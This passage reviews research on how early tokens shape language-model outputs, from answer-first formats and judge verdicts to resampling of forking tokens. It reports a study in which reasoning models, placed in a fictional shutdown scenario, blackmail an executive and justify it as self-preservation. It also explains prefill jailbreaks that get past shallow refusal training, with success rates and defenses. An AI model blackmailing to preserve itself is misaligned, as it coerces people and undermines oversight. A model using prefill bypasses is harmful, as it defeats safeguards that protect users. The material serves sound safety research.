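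### Diffusion models can print the answer first and settle it last

Yu and colleagues designed their problems to compare autoregressive models with diffusion language models. A diffusion model starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, usually starting with the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability, regardless of their position. It can therefore place the answer at the top of the response but fill it in last.

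LLaDA-8B, a model of this type, solved 69.0% of the same problems with reasoning first and 57.3% with the answer first, a relative drop of 17%. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen's largest drop across all their tests was 67%. For LLaDA, they report a maximum of 4% in one place and 14% in another, both lower than the 17% in their own detailed results. LLaDA's losses are still far smaller than Qwen's, but it was also much less accurate to begin with. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from an autoregressive one, had an intermediate drop of about 46% on GSM8K.

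LLaDA took longer to fill in harder answers. It filled in the answer to X + Y + Z after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to (X − Y × Z) × W after about 203. The delay did not help with calculations the model could not do at all, and LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems when it had to print the answer first.

LLaDA and Qwen differ in more than the order in which they write, so the researchers tested the effect of order by forcing LLaDA to write from left to right. Its relative drop grew from 17% to 26%. Being able to settle the answer late therefore helped, but most of the difference from Qwen's 68% must come from something else.

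A diffusion model can also settle its answer too soon, and a reader of the finished text would not notice. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measures commitment by the step at which each token becomes permanent. When LLaDA-8B was given 512 positions to solve competition maths problems, the answer became permanent before half of the reasoning printed above it in 73.9% of responses. On GSM8K this happened in 15.9% of responses, and adding an instruction to think step by step raised the share to 24.5%.

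The researchers then let the model fill in only positions close to the leftmost blank. With the step-by-step instruction, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.3% to 83.2%. Among the wrong answers to the standard prompt, this restriction corrected 59.5% of those that had settled before the reasoning and 16.4% of the rest.

Restricting every position changes much more than when the model answers, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a narrower test. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and reserved a single blank for the option letter. In one condition, the model could not fill that blank until about halfway through generation. In the other, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled in at about the same time as the answer. Accuracy was higher when they blocked the answer instead of the reasoning token, by 2.5 points for LLaDA-8B, 2.2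 points for its successor LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 points for Dream-7B.

This is good evidence that settling an answer early can cause errors, but it doesn't separate the two explanations, because the delay both gives the model more reasoning to use when it answers and keeps the answer from influencing that reasoning. The reserved blank also makes the problem worse than usual. LLaDA-8B filled it in after about 2% of the steps, compared with 23% when it wrote freely on the competition problems. Settling an answer later also doesn't always improve it. When Yeom and colleagues varied how far ahead the model could write, accuracy did not rise steadily as answers settled later, and the restriction had no measurable benefit on two programming tests.

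### The order of fields in structured output

Programs that call a language model often need the response in JSON, a text format with named fields. A developer who lists an "answer" field before a "reasoning" field makes the model answer first, perhaps without meaning to. Sometimes the model puts the answer first without being told to. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on joining the last letters of words, using JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. The model put the answer before the reason in every response. JSON mode did much worse than a prompt that simply asked for JSON, and the researchers attributed the gap to the lost chain of thought. On classification tasks, such as choosing a medical diagnosis from a list, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better.

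Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, tested GPT-4o on reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark, changing only whether the reasoning field or the answer field came first. The model answered the questions three times in each order. It scored 46.67% with reasoning first and 33.33% with the answer first. The test was small and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (35 to 58% and 23 to 45%), but a question-by-question comparison gave a p-value below 0.01.

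*Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, an undated blog post, tested a similar swap on four models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. When the models had to name the style of a painting, order changed their accuracy by less than 2 points, which is not surprising because recognizing a style probably takes little written reasoning. In a harder version, the models had to turn the style into a number and then pick a string of matching length. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.9% with the answer first and 10.2% with the reasoning first, while the other three models changed by less than 2 points in either direction. No model scored much above 10% in either order, so we can learn little from this task about how order affects the other three.

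A format can also leave no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini difficult maths problems and forced it to respond with a function call, a structured message that passes values to another program. The model filled in the values without writing any reasoning and got 10% right, compared with about 60% with an ordinary chain of thought. This is a clear case of too little computation, because the answer had almost no later text to influence.

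Comparing JSON with ordinary prose is a poor way to measure the effect of order, because the format itself can lower accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking six open-weight models for a structured format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Preventing the models from writing tokens that break the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. In the three models tested in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.3 points. The effect of order is therefore easiest to measure in experiments like Castillo's, which keep the format the same and change only the order of the fields.

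### Verdicts from model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two responses is better. They commonly get the verdict either by extracting it from the judge's written response or by comparing the probabilities of the verdict tokens, such as "X" and "Y", at the first position. The second method takes less computation and always returns a verdict, even if the judge would have written something else.

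*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two methods on five small open-weight judges with thinking turned off. Although the prompt required exactly one character, three Qwen3 models would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs in a benchmark of mostly technical questions. Small changes in wording had a large effect. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B opened with a verdict from 51% to 68%.

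To test the forced verdicts, the researchers showed each pair of responses in both orders. A consistent judge should prefer the same response each time. On 924 pairs, a judge did not open with a verdict in both orders. The first-token verdict switched to the other response on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reasoning. In 827 of the 829 first-token switches, the method had picked whichever response came first. These forced verdicts mostly reflected a preference for the first position, and the judges had not yet reached a judgement that their later text could rationalize.

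More computation reduced this bias without making the judges much more accurate. Accuracy differed between the two methods by less than one point in seven of ten conditions and by at most 6.7 points. Both methods were close to chance on the pairs where the judge had not opened with a verdict, which suggests these questions were too hard for the judges even with written reasoning.

Judges that opened with a verdict rarely changed it. Qwen3-4B ended on the opposite verdict in 15 of 271 cases (5.5%), Phi-3.5-mini in 14 of 257 (5.4%) and Qwen3-8B in 8 of 285 (2.8%). Llama-3.1-8B never did so in 300 cases. A typical reversal opened with "X" and, after reasoning, concluded that response Y was better. The low rates could mean that the opening verdict strongly influences the conclusion, but they would also be low if the opening verdict usually matched what the judge would have concluded anyway. To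 distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to start the judge's answer with the opposite verdict and measure how often it still reaches its original one.

Larger judges are also inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) gave judges each pair of responses in both orders and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Increasing a model's reasoning depth helped only slightly, while asking the judge to write its own grading criteria reduced inconsistency within pairs by 16.1%. The content of a judge's reasoning before its verdict may therefore matter more than its length.

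### Does order still matter for reasoning models?

When a reasoning model opens its visible response with an answer a, that answer comes from p(a | x, h), where x is the prompt and h is the thinking before the response. Putting the explanation first only adds text between h and the answer. If the thinking already contains the solution, the order of the visible response should make little difference to accuracy.

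None of the experiments above tests this directly by swapping the order of the visible answer and reasoning while a reasoning model thinks first. The closest evidence comes from work on output formats. Lee and colleagues found that thinking first recovered most of the accuracy that open-weight models lost to structured formats on reasoning tasks. But when Qwen3-32B had to write prose in LaTeX, a markup language, its quality score fell by 8.4 points with thinking and 6.8 without it. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, even with thinking turned off. Better training may therefore reduce some of the losses from formatting without any hidden reasoning.

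*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) suggests that visible reasoning can improve accuracy even when a model also uses hidden thinking. Models had to classify items under made-up labels that were defined only in the description of the JSON field. Adding a required reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points wherever there was room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited even with thinking set to medium, and thinking alone did not bring a comparable gain. The experiment did not test the reasoning field after the label, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the order.

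The amount of thinking also matters. In an early run for *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B appeared to score only 27.2% on a structured-output test because the set-up had cut its thinking short. A model cut off this way may have to answer before reaching the result it needs, much like an older model that opens with "Yes" or "No".

So whether the visible response gives the answer or the reasoning first probably matters much less for a reasoning model that has already thought for long enough. However, a direct comparison of the two orders is missing, and an early guess within the thinking can still influence the final answer.

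## Experiments with fixed openings: prefilled text, refusals and self-correction

Model judges rarely reverse their opening verdicts, but that doesn't show whether the verdict influences the conclusion. Researchers can test this by prefilling the response with "Yes" on half of the runs and "No" on the other half. The opening then doesn't depend on the question or on anything the model has computed about it, so any systematic difference in the conclusions must come from the opening.

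A model continues a supplied opening exactly as it would if it had sampled the same tokens itself, because its activations depend only on the tokens in the prefix. The opening also does not change the activations over the prompt, because each position receives information only from earlier positions.

A prefill measures how much an opening changes the outcome, but not how often the model would write that opening. In the earlier answer-first example, the model opened with "Yes" 60% of the time, and the first token accounted for about 77% of the variance in the final answer. If the model opened with "Yes" only 1% of the time, prefilling each opening would show the same effect, but the first token would account for only about 10% of the variance. Long openings raise another problem because they contain facts and half-finished arguments as well as a verdict, and the continuation can depend on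 any of these.

### Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

Much of the work with prefills concerns refusals, the responses in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models from which their developers had made them. The base models had not gone through safety training. The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, at each token yₖ of an answer, how far the chat model's next-token distribution had moved from the base model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

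Dₖ = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

Dₖ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. In both pairs of models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins.

A model can look safe even if training has changed only the probability of the first token. By the chain rule, the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. The model then never writes the harmful answer unaided, but always completes it if someone else supplies the first token.

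Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first 5 to 40 tokens of the harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses that GPT-4 judged harmful, before and after the extra training they designed as a remedy.

| Tokens supplied | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

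The original model's rate was close to zero without a supplied opening. The first five tokens produced most of the increase, and the next 35 added only 15 points.

Fixed openings can also make harmful responses less common. The Gemma base model gave harmful responses to 85.4% of the requests. This fell to 14.1% when the response opened with "I apologize" and to 1.0% when it opened with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had no safety training, so the drop must come from ordinary patterns of language, in which a text that begins by declining to do something rarely goes on to do it. Training a model to write such an opening is therefore a simple way to make it refuse.

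Qi and colleagues argue that nothing in the usual training methods pushes a model to change more than the opening of its responses. People who write example responses don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on responses that it samples itself. Once it opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

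The researchers supplied the missing examples by training the model to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half of the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model helpful, they mixed in harmless instructions with its original responses. Its win rate against an older model on a general test dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its divergence from the base model also increased at later tokens. Such a large change from so few examples, with the same architecture, suggests that gaps in the training data were a major reason harmful openings had so much influence.

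### Refusing at greater depth

Recovery training like that of Qi and colleagues helps models refuse after a supplied opening, but it helps less as the opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens and counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens. On one set of harmful requests, 25 supplied tokens cut the refusal rate of ordinary chat models from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often after short openings, but less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. For Gemma-2-9B with this training, the rate was between 47% and 61%, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% without it.

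Zhang, Estornell and colleagues then found a way to recover refusals without changing the model. Chat software places a short marker before each of the model's turns. Their program inserts this marker again partway through a response and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program stops the response. Otherwise it discards them and the original response continues. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

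The researchers also trained a probe on the activations at the inserted marker. It separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. When the program used it to stop responses, the refusal rate stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens, including for the DeepSeek model. A probe on the last token of the response did less well. The information needed to refuse was still available deep in a harmful response, but the models rarely used it while continuing their own text. The marker seems to help by giving the model a new first token, which is where it learned to refuse.

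Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tried to make the refusal itself more robust. They used a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, much like the yes/no direction that Cox and colleagues used for answers. They trained models to refuse while randomly removing this direction at different layers and tokens. Some of their training examples also began with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. They report that six kinds of attack succeeded about 95% less often across four model families.

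Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, looked for a new refusal direction in each of ten rounds of training. In each round, the model had to learn to refuse with all the directions found so far removed. They aimed to give it several independent ways to refuse, so that it would still refuse if one failed. The training included no harmful openings, but it cut the average success rate of such openings from 49.6% to 21.7%, across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens.

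Most of that average comes from one model. The success rate was at most 5.5% for both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, and it stayed stable as the opening grew. For Llama3-8B it was between 83.5% and 87.5%, which contributes about 17 of the 21.7 points. Yet Llama3-8B had the best results of the five models against attacks that change only the user's prompt, which succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on average. It had learned several ways to refuse when it began a response itself, but a supplied opening still bypassed nearly all of them. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training on such openings. They tested no reasoning models.

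### What a harmful opening changes inside the network

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found evidence that four small open models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, still represent a request as harmful when they answer it after a compliant opening. A probe at the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.99. Its average score was between 0.91 and 0.98 on requests that a model answered after a compliant opening, about as high as on requests that it refused without one.

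Part of this result was guaranteed, because an opening cannot alter activations at earlier positions. The experiment also showed that the signal was strong to begin with and that the models complied anyway. The signal still had some influence when the opening was weaker. In a test with 41 refusals and 29 compliant responses, the probe's score predicted which requests the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.72.

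Kwon then steered the smallest model back towards refusal by adding the probe's direction to its activations at different points in the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. Steering over the first half of this stretch restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as often as steering over all of it (41%). Steering over the second half restored it in only 6%, even at double strength, and steering at a single token at the start restored it in 9%. The decision therefore depended on several early tokens. The supplied words were essential, since steering only the tokens that the model had generated restored refusal in at most 3% of cases.

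Another experiment tested how the opening affects later text through attention, which lets each position in a transformer draw on information from earlier ones. When Kwon blocked attention from the first generated tokens to the supplied opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt instead gave a refusal rate of 1%. The effect was partial, since most responses still complied when attention to the opening was blocked.

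The most useful comparison for factual verdicts used a base model with no safety training. Blocking attention to the opening cut its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave a similar result. These models had no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so Kwon attributes most of the opening's influence to the ordinary dependence of later text on earlier text. Safety training mainly affected what the chat model did when attention to the opening was blocked. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's tests of small open models, and it may not apply to models that reason at length before responding.

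### Providers now restrict prefills

These experiments require control over the first tokens of a response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but outside researchers no longer have it for Claude 4.6 and later models, which do not support prefills. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview does not support them either, but earlier models still do. In 2025, Anthropic recommended prefills to developers as a "powerful technique", though they did not work in Claude's extended thinking mode.

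Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It does not mention attacks on refusals, although it lists getting around unnecessary refusals among the former uses of prefills. Developers can still attribute words to Claude by writing assistant messages earlier in a conversation.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on some recent Claude models, developers also can no longer change the messages before a thinking block and send the block back with them. They can instead drop the thinking and continue without it. Anthropic introduced this rule to stop others from training their models on Claude's reasoning, but it also makes it harder to test how Claude's existing reasoning would continue after an altered conversation.

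### Errors in the model's own response

Prefills can also contain harmless mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own response as readily as the same error from a user. In one example, a user asks what 1 + 1 equals and adds that the answer is 3, and the model explains that it is 2. When "The answer is 3" is already in the model's own response, the model ends its turn without correcting the error.

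Tsui used three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths problems with a reasoning error inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 maths problems with genuine errors from earlier model-written solutions. The measure is called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

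A blind spot of 0% means that the location of the error makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own response. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For every 100 errors these models recovered from in a user's message, they recovered from about 36 in their own responses. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

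Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same model could correct the same error when it appeared in the user's message. This makes the experiment a better test of how a stated answer influences later text than comparing the accuracy of answer-first and reasoning-first formats. But the two conditions differ in more than the apparent source of the error. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new turn and has to write something, whereas an error at the end of its own response may look like a finished answer, after which it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position in the conversation. In this respect, the result resembles the recovery of refusals in *Any-Depth Alignment*, where starting a new turn also brought back a behaviour that the model did not show in the middle of its own text.

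Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers after an error in the model's own response.

| Model family | Without reasoning mode or training | The same model with "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
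| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, so they did slightly better when the error was in their own response. An early wrong statement therefore did little to lock these models into a wrong conclusion. For the other models, adding "Wait" could undo most of the effect of a supplied error. However, Tsui added the word only to responses that contained a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would also make a model abandon a correct answer.

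The difference between the two groups probably comes from training. In five common datasets for training ordinary chat models, the typical response contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". Two of the three datasets with reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 such words per response. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model became better at correcting errors in maths, which suggests that it had learned to correct errors in general.

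Tsui also compared activations inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own response. Subtracting the user-message average from the model-response average gave a direction for conversational role. Steering the models towards the user side increased correction, while steering with a random vector of the same length generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to increase correction through a different mechanism.

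The 64.5% figure applies to errors that someone else inserted, many of which the model would not have made itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message, the models reached the right final answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. This is a lower bound on how many errors they had the knowledge to correct. GPT-4 recognized far more, 87% of false claims, in the 2023 snowballing experiment, but there it only had to judge a single claim. Most of the errors in Tsui's test may therefore reflect missing ability, with only a minority reflecting a failure to use knowledge the model has.

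### Disowning supplied words

A model can continue from prefilled text and later deny that it intended that text. The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by placing an unrelated word in Claude's response and then asking whether Claude had intended it. Claude usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a vector representing the word to Claude's activations at positions before the word appeared. Claude accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

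This is consistent with supplied and sampled tokens having identical effects. Claude has no record of who wrote the word, but its earlier activations can make the word more or less expected, and its answer seems to depend partly on how well the word fits them. If Lindsey had supplied the word that Claude was about to write anyway, nothing in the network would have differed between the two cases.

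The invented reasons are post-hoc rationalization, since Lindsey had chosen the word. They also show that a model's account of its choice can depend on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text. Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable and varies with context, so in an ordinary response, a model's statement that it did or did not mean its opening is weak evidence of whether it did.

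### What refusals can show about factual verdicts

Models are trained to refuse, so they don't have to infer from evidence that "I cannot help with that" is correct. The shallow refusals of 2024 partly reflect how developers taught models to refuse. The success rates of harmful openings are therefore a poor guide to how often a model that opens with "No" on a factual question will keep to that answer.

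The mechanism may carry over to factual questions better than the rates do. In Kwon's experiments, an opening strongly influenced even base models with no trained refusal. Qi and colleagues found that a few words of apology made base models decline most harmful requests. Both results fit a general tendency to continue a text consistently, which should also apply after "Yes" or "No". Refusals test this tendency more cleanly than factual questions in one way. The small models already represented the request as harmful before the response began, so their compliance can't be due to too little computation.

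Training also seems to have a similar effect on refusals and self-correction. Models became much more likely to abandon a bad opening after training on a few hundred examples of late refusals or a few thousand reasoning traces. If this holds for factual verdicts, an opening's influence will depend on how often the model's training included changes of course, and results from older chat models will overstate that influence in current reasoning models.

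Tsui's experiment comes closest to testing factual verdicts, but it supplies only wrong answers and solutions. To measure directly how much an opening sways the verdict, researchers would need to try both "Yes" and "No" openings on the same questions and vary how much reasoning follows. The amount of reasoning matters because a factual response can produce evidence against its own opening. If a model opens by denying that 9677 is prime and then correctly divides it by every prime up to 97, it will get a remainder each time, which proves that the number is prime. A harmful response contains no comparable calculation that could prove its opening wrong.

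## Resampling experiments: which tokens change the outcome

A prefill shows how one chosen opening affects a response. To find out which of a response's own tokens change the outcome, researchers go through it position by position, substitute other tokens the model could plausibly have written there, and check which answers the continuations reach. Because this method tests every position the same way, it can also show whether the tokens that settle an answer tend to come early.

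### Trying the alternatives at each position

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a resampling procedure. The model first writes one response, called the base path, and the researchers record the most probable tokens at each position. For each of these tokens with a probability of at least 5%, they add the token to the unchanged text before that position and sample 30 continuations. A second model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

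Let o(t, v) be the distribution of final answers after token v. Weighting these distributions by the probability of each token gives the distribution just before the model chooses token t:

o(t) = Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · o(t, v)

For a yes/no question, the "yes" share of o(t) estimates M, the probability that the response will end on "yes". If o(t) changes sharply along the base path, a token the model wrote changed M. If o(t, v) differs sharply between two values of v, another probable token would have changed M. Bigelow and colleagues call such positions forking tokens.

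To find sudden changes, they measured how far o(t) had moved from its starting value and fitted the resulting curve with straight segments. A change point is a position where one segment ends and another begins. They counted a response as having a change point only if the data favoured at least one change point over none by a factor of more than nine.

### Forking tokens in GPT-3.5

The researchers analysed GPT-3.5's responses to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of following the base path to its end without sampling an alternative token that greatly changes the outcome. For a question with two possible answers, a shift from an even split to about 92% against 8% would be large enough to count.

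| Task | Responses with a change point | Chance of avoiding a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
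| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In most responses without a change point, GPT-3.5 favoured one answer throughout. The low figures in the last column suggest that many unlikely forks add up over a response. These figures are less reliable than the change points, though, because each comparison uses 30 continuations per token at a single position, and chance differences also add up over a response.

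One HotpotQA question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where GPT-3.5 generated "Mia" instead of "Robin". Almost every continuation from there gave the answer as Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. GPT-3.5 then generated the false claim that Sara had appeared in the film in question. This claim fits the description of a rationalization because it came after the answer had settled. The first 33 tokens do not fit that description, because the answer was still open when GPT-3.5 generated them.

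Other forks were harder to anticipate. In a maths problem about electricity use, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" switched the most likely answer between $3,528 and $504. Both answers were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely at the start.

### Separating forks from sampling noise

A curve based on 30 continuations per token fluctuates even when the underlying answer probabilities stay the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this movement is real. They resampled two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 200 continuations for each probable token and 1.77 billion tokens in total. As they added continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes only at a few forks. The remaining noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of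 samples, as expected from sampling error alone. Most tokens therefore barely affected the answer, and much of the movement seen in smaller experiments was probably noise.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked only for tokens that reduce the chance of a correct answer. They sampled 64 continuations after every token in responses from seven small models to 230 maths problems. A cliff token is one where the success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error, or at least 0.18 in total. In one response, Llama-3.1-8B was factorizing 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3. Most continuations from there gave the wrong answer.

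The researchers then sampled new continuations of incorrect responses, starting just before and just after the first cliff token. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time without the cliff token and 23% with it. Because the continuations were new, noise in the original search could not have produced this gap.

Of the 358 responses with at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended correctly, so a cliff does not always lock in a failure. In one of them, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and checked its arithmetic. Neither cliff was the miscalculated number, so the token that makes failure likely may not be the visible mistake.

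Some of the cliffs are probably false alarms. In Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs were at tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 99%. Because the success rate is a martingale, such a token can lower it by at most about 0.01. If a model is certain to take a wrong step, its chance of success is already low beforehand. A measured drop of 0.18 at such a token must come from noise or a mismatch between the original response and the resampling. When the true success rate stays at 0.5, the test flags about one token in 400 by chance, which is enough to produce false cliffs in long responses. Ko and colleagues instead interpret these cases as a distinct type of cliff that becomes more common in larger models.

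### How much the first reasoning step matters

Larger units of text can have larger effects. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), Liao, Chen and colleagues examined the first step of long chains of thought. They sampled 64 responses per question from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition maths, and kept the 38 questions it got right only some of the time. The first step ended where the model switched approach with a word such as "Alternatively". The researchers made the model answer from that step alone, then compared this answer with the one it reached after its full reasoning.

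The final answer was correct 79.7% of the time when the early answer was correct, and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong. Hard questions make both answers more likely to be wrong, but the gap remained between 33 and 43 percentage points when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty. An early answer may be wrong because the model had not finished the calculation, rather than because the first step contained an error.

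A second experiment introduced an error directly. The researchers took the conclusion of a correct response, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They placed this text, followed by "Alternatively", at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. The table compares the model's accuracy after the altered and unaltered text.

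| Model | Altered first step | Correct first step | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4% | 95.4% | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.5% | 94.8% | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.8% | 100.0% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 96.0% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 71.4% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.7% | 100.0% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 78.7% | 100.0% | 21.3 |

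The wrong number clearly affected the outcome, but the three largest models still overcame it in about 75% to 86% of cases. Because the supplied text was close to a finished solution, the experiment tests the influence of a wrong result more than that of an ordinary first step.

Liao and colleagues used the first step to save computation. They generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, scored them with a separate reward model, and continued only the best 16. A majority vote over these 16 responses was about as accurate as a vote over all 64 (average changes ranged from −0.8 to +1.1 points) and used over 70% fewer tokens. A vote over 16 responses chosen without scoring used 75% fewer tokens and was only 1.7 to 2.5 points less accurate. Most of the saving came from sampling fewer full responses, and choosing good openings added 0.9 to 3.3 points of accuracy.

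### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

Resampling every token of a long chain of thought takes a lot of compute, so in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten hard maths problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect response, averaging 144 sentences.

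For each sentence S, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. T often meant the same as S, which says nothing about what would happen without S. They therefore kept only the cases where T had a different meaning, written T ≉ S, and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the final answer with S in place, A′ is the answer after a replacement, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for refusals. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked on an earlier step, had a greater effect than calculations and recalled facts. Under forced answering, calculations ranked highest, because a calculation brings the model closer to an answer it can state immediately. Resampling attributes a calculation's effect to an earlier plan if that plan makes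 the calculation almost inevitable.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. It worked out only much later that 20 was wrong because leading zeros don't count. The early wrong answer lowered the chance of success but did not determine the outcome.

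A model can also write the same idea again after researchers remove it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled until an idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and counted the attempts. It studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI agent, about to be shut down, can blackmail an executive. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail changed it more. The self-preservation sentences seem to have been rationalizations for a decision that came from elsewhere in the reasoning.

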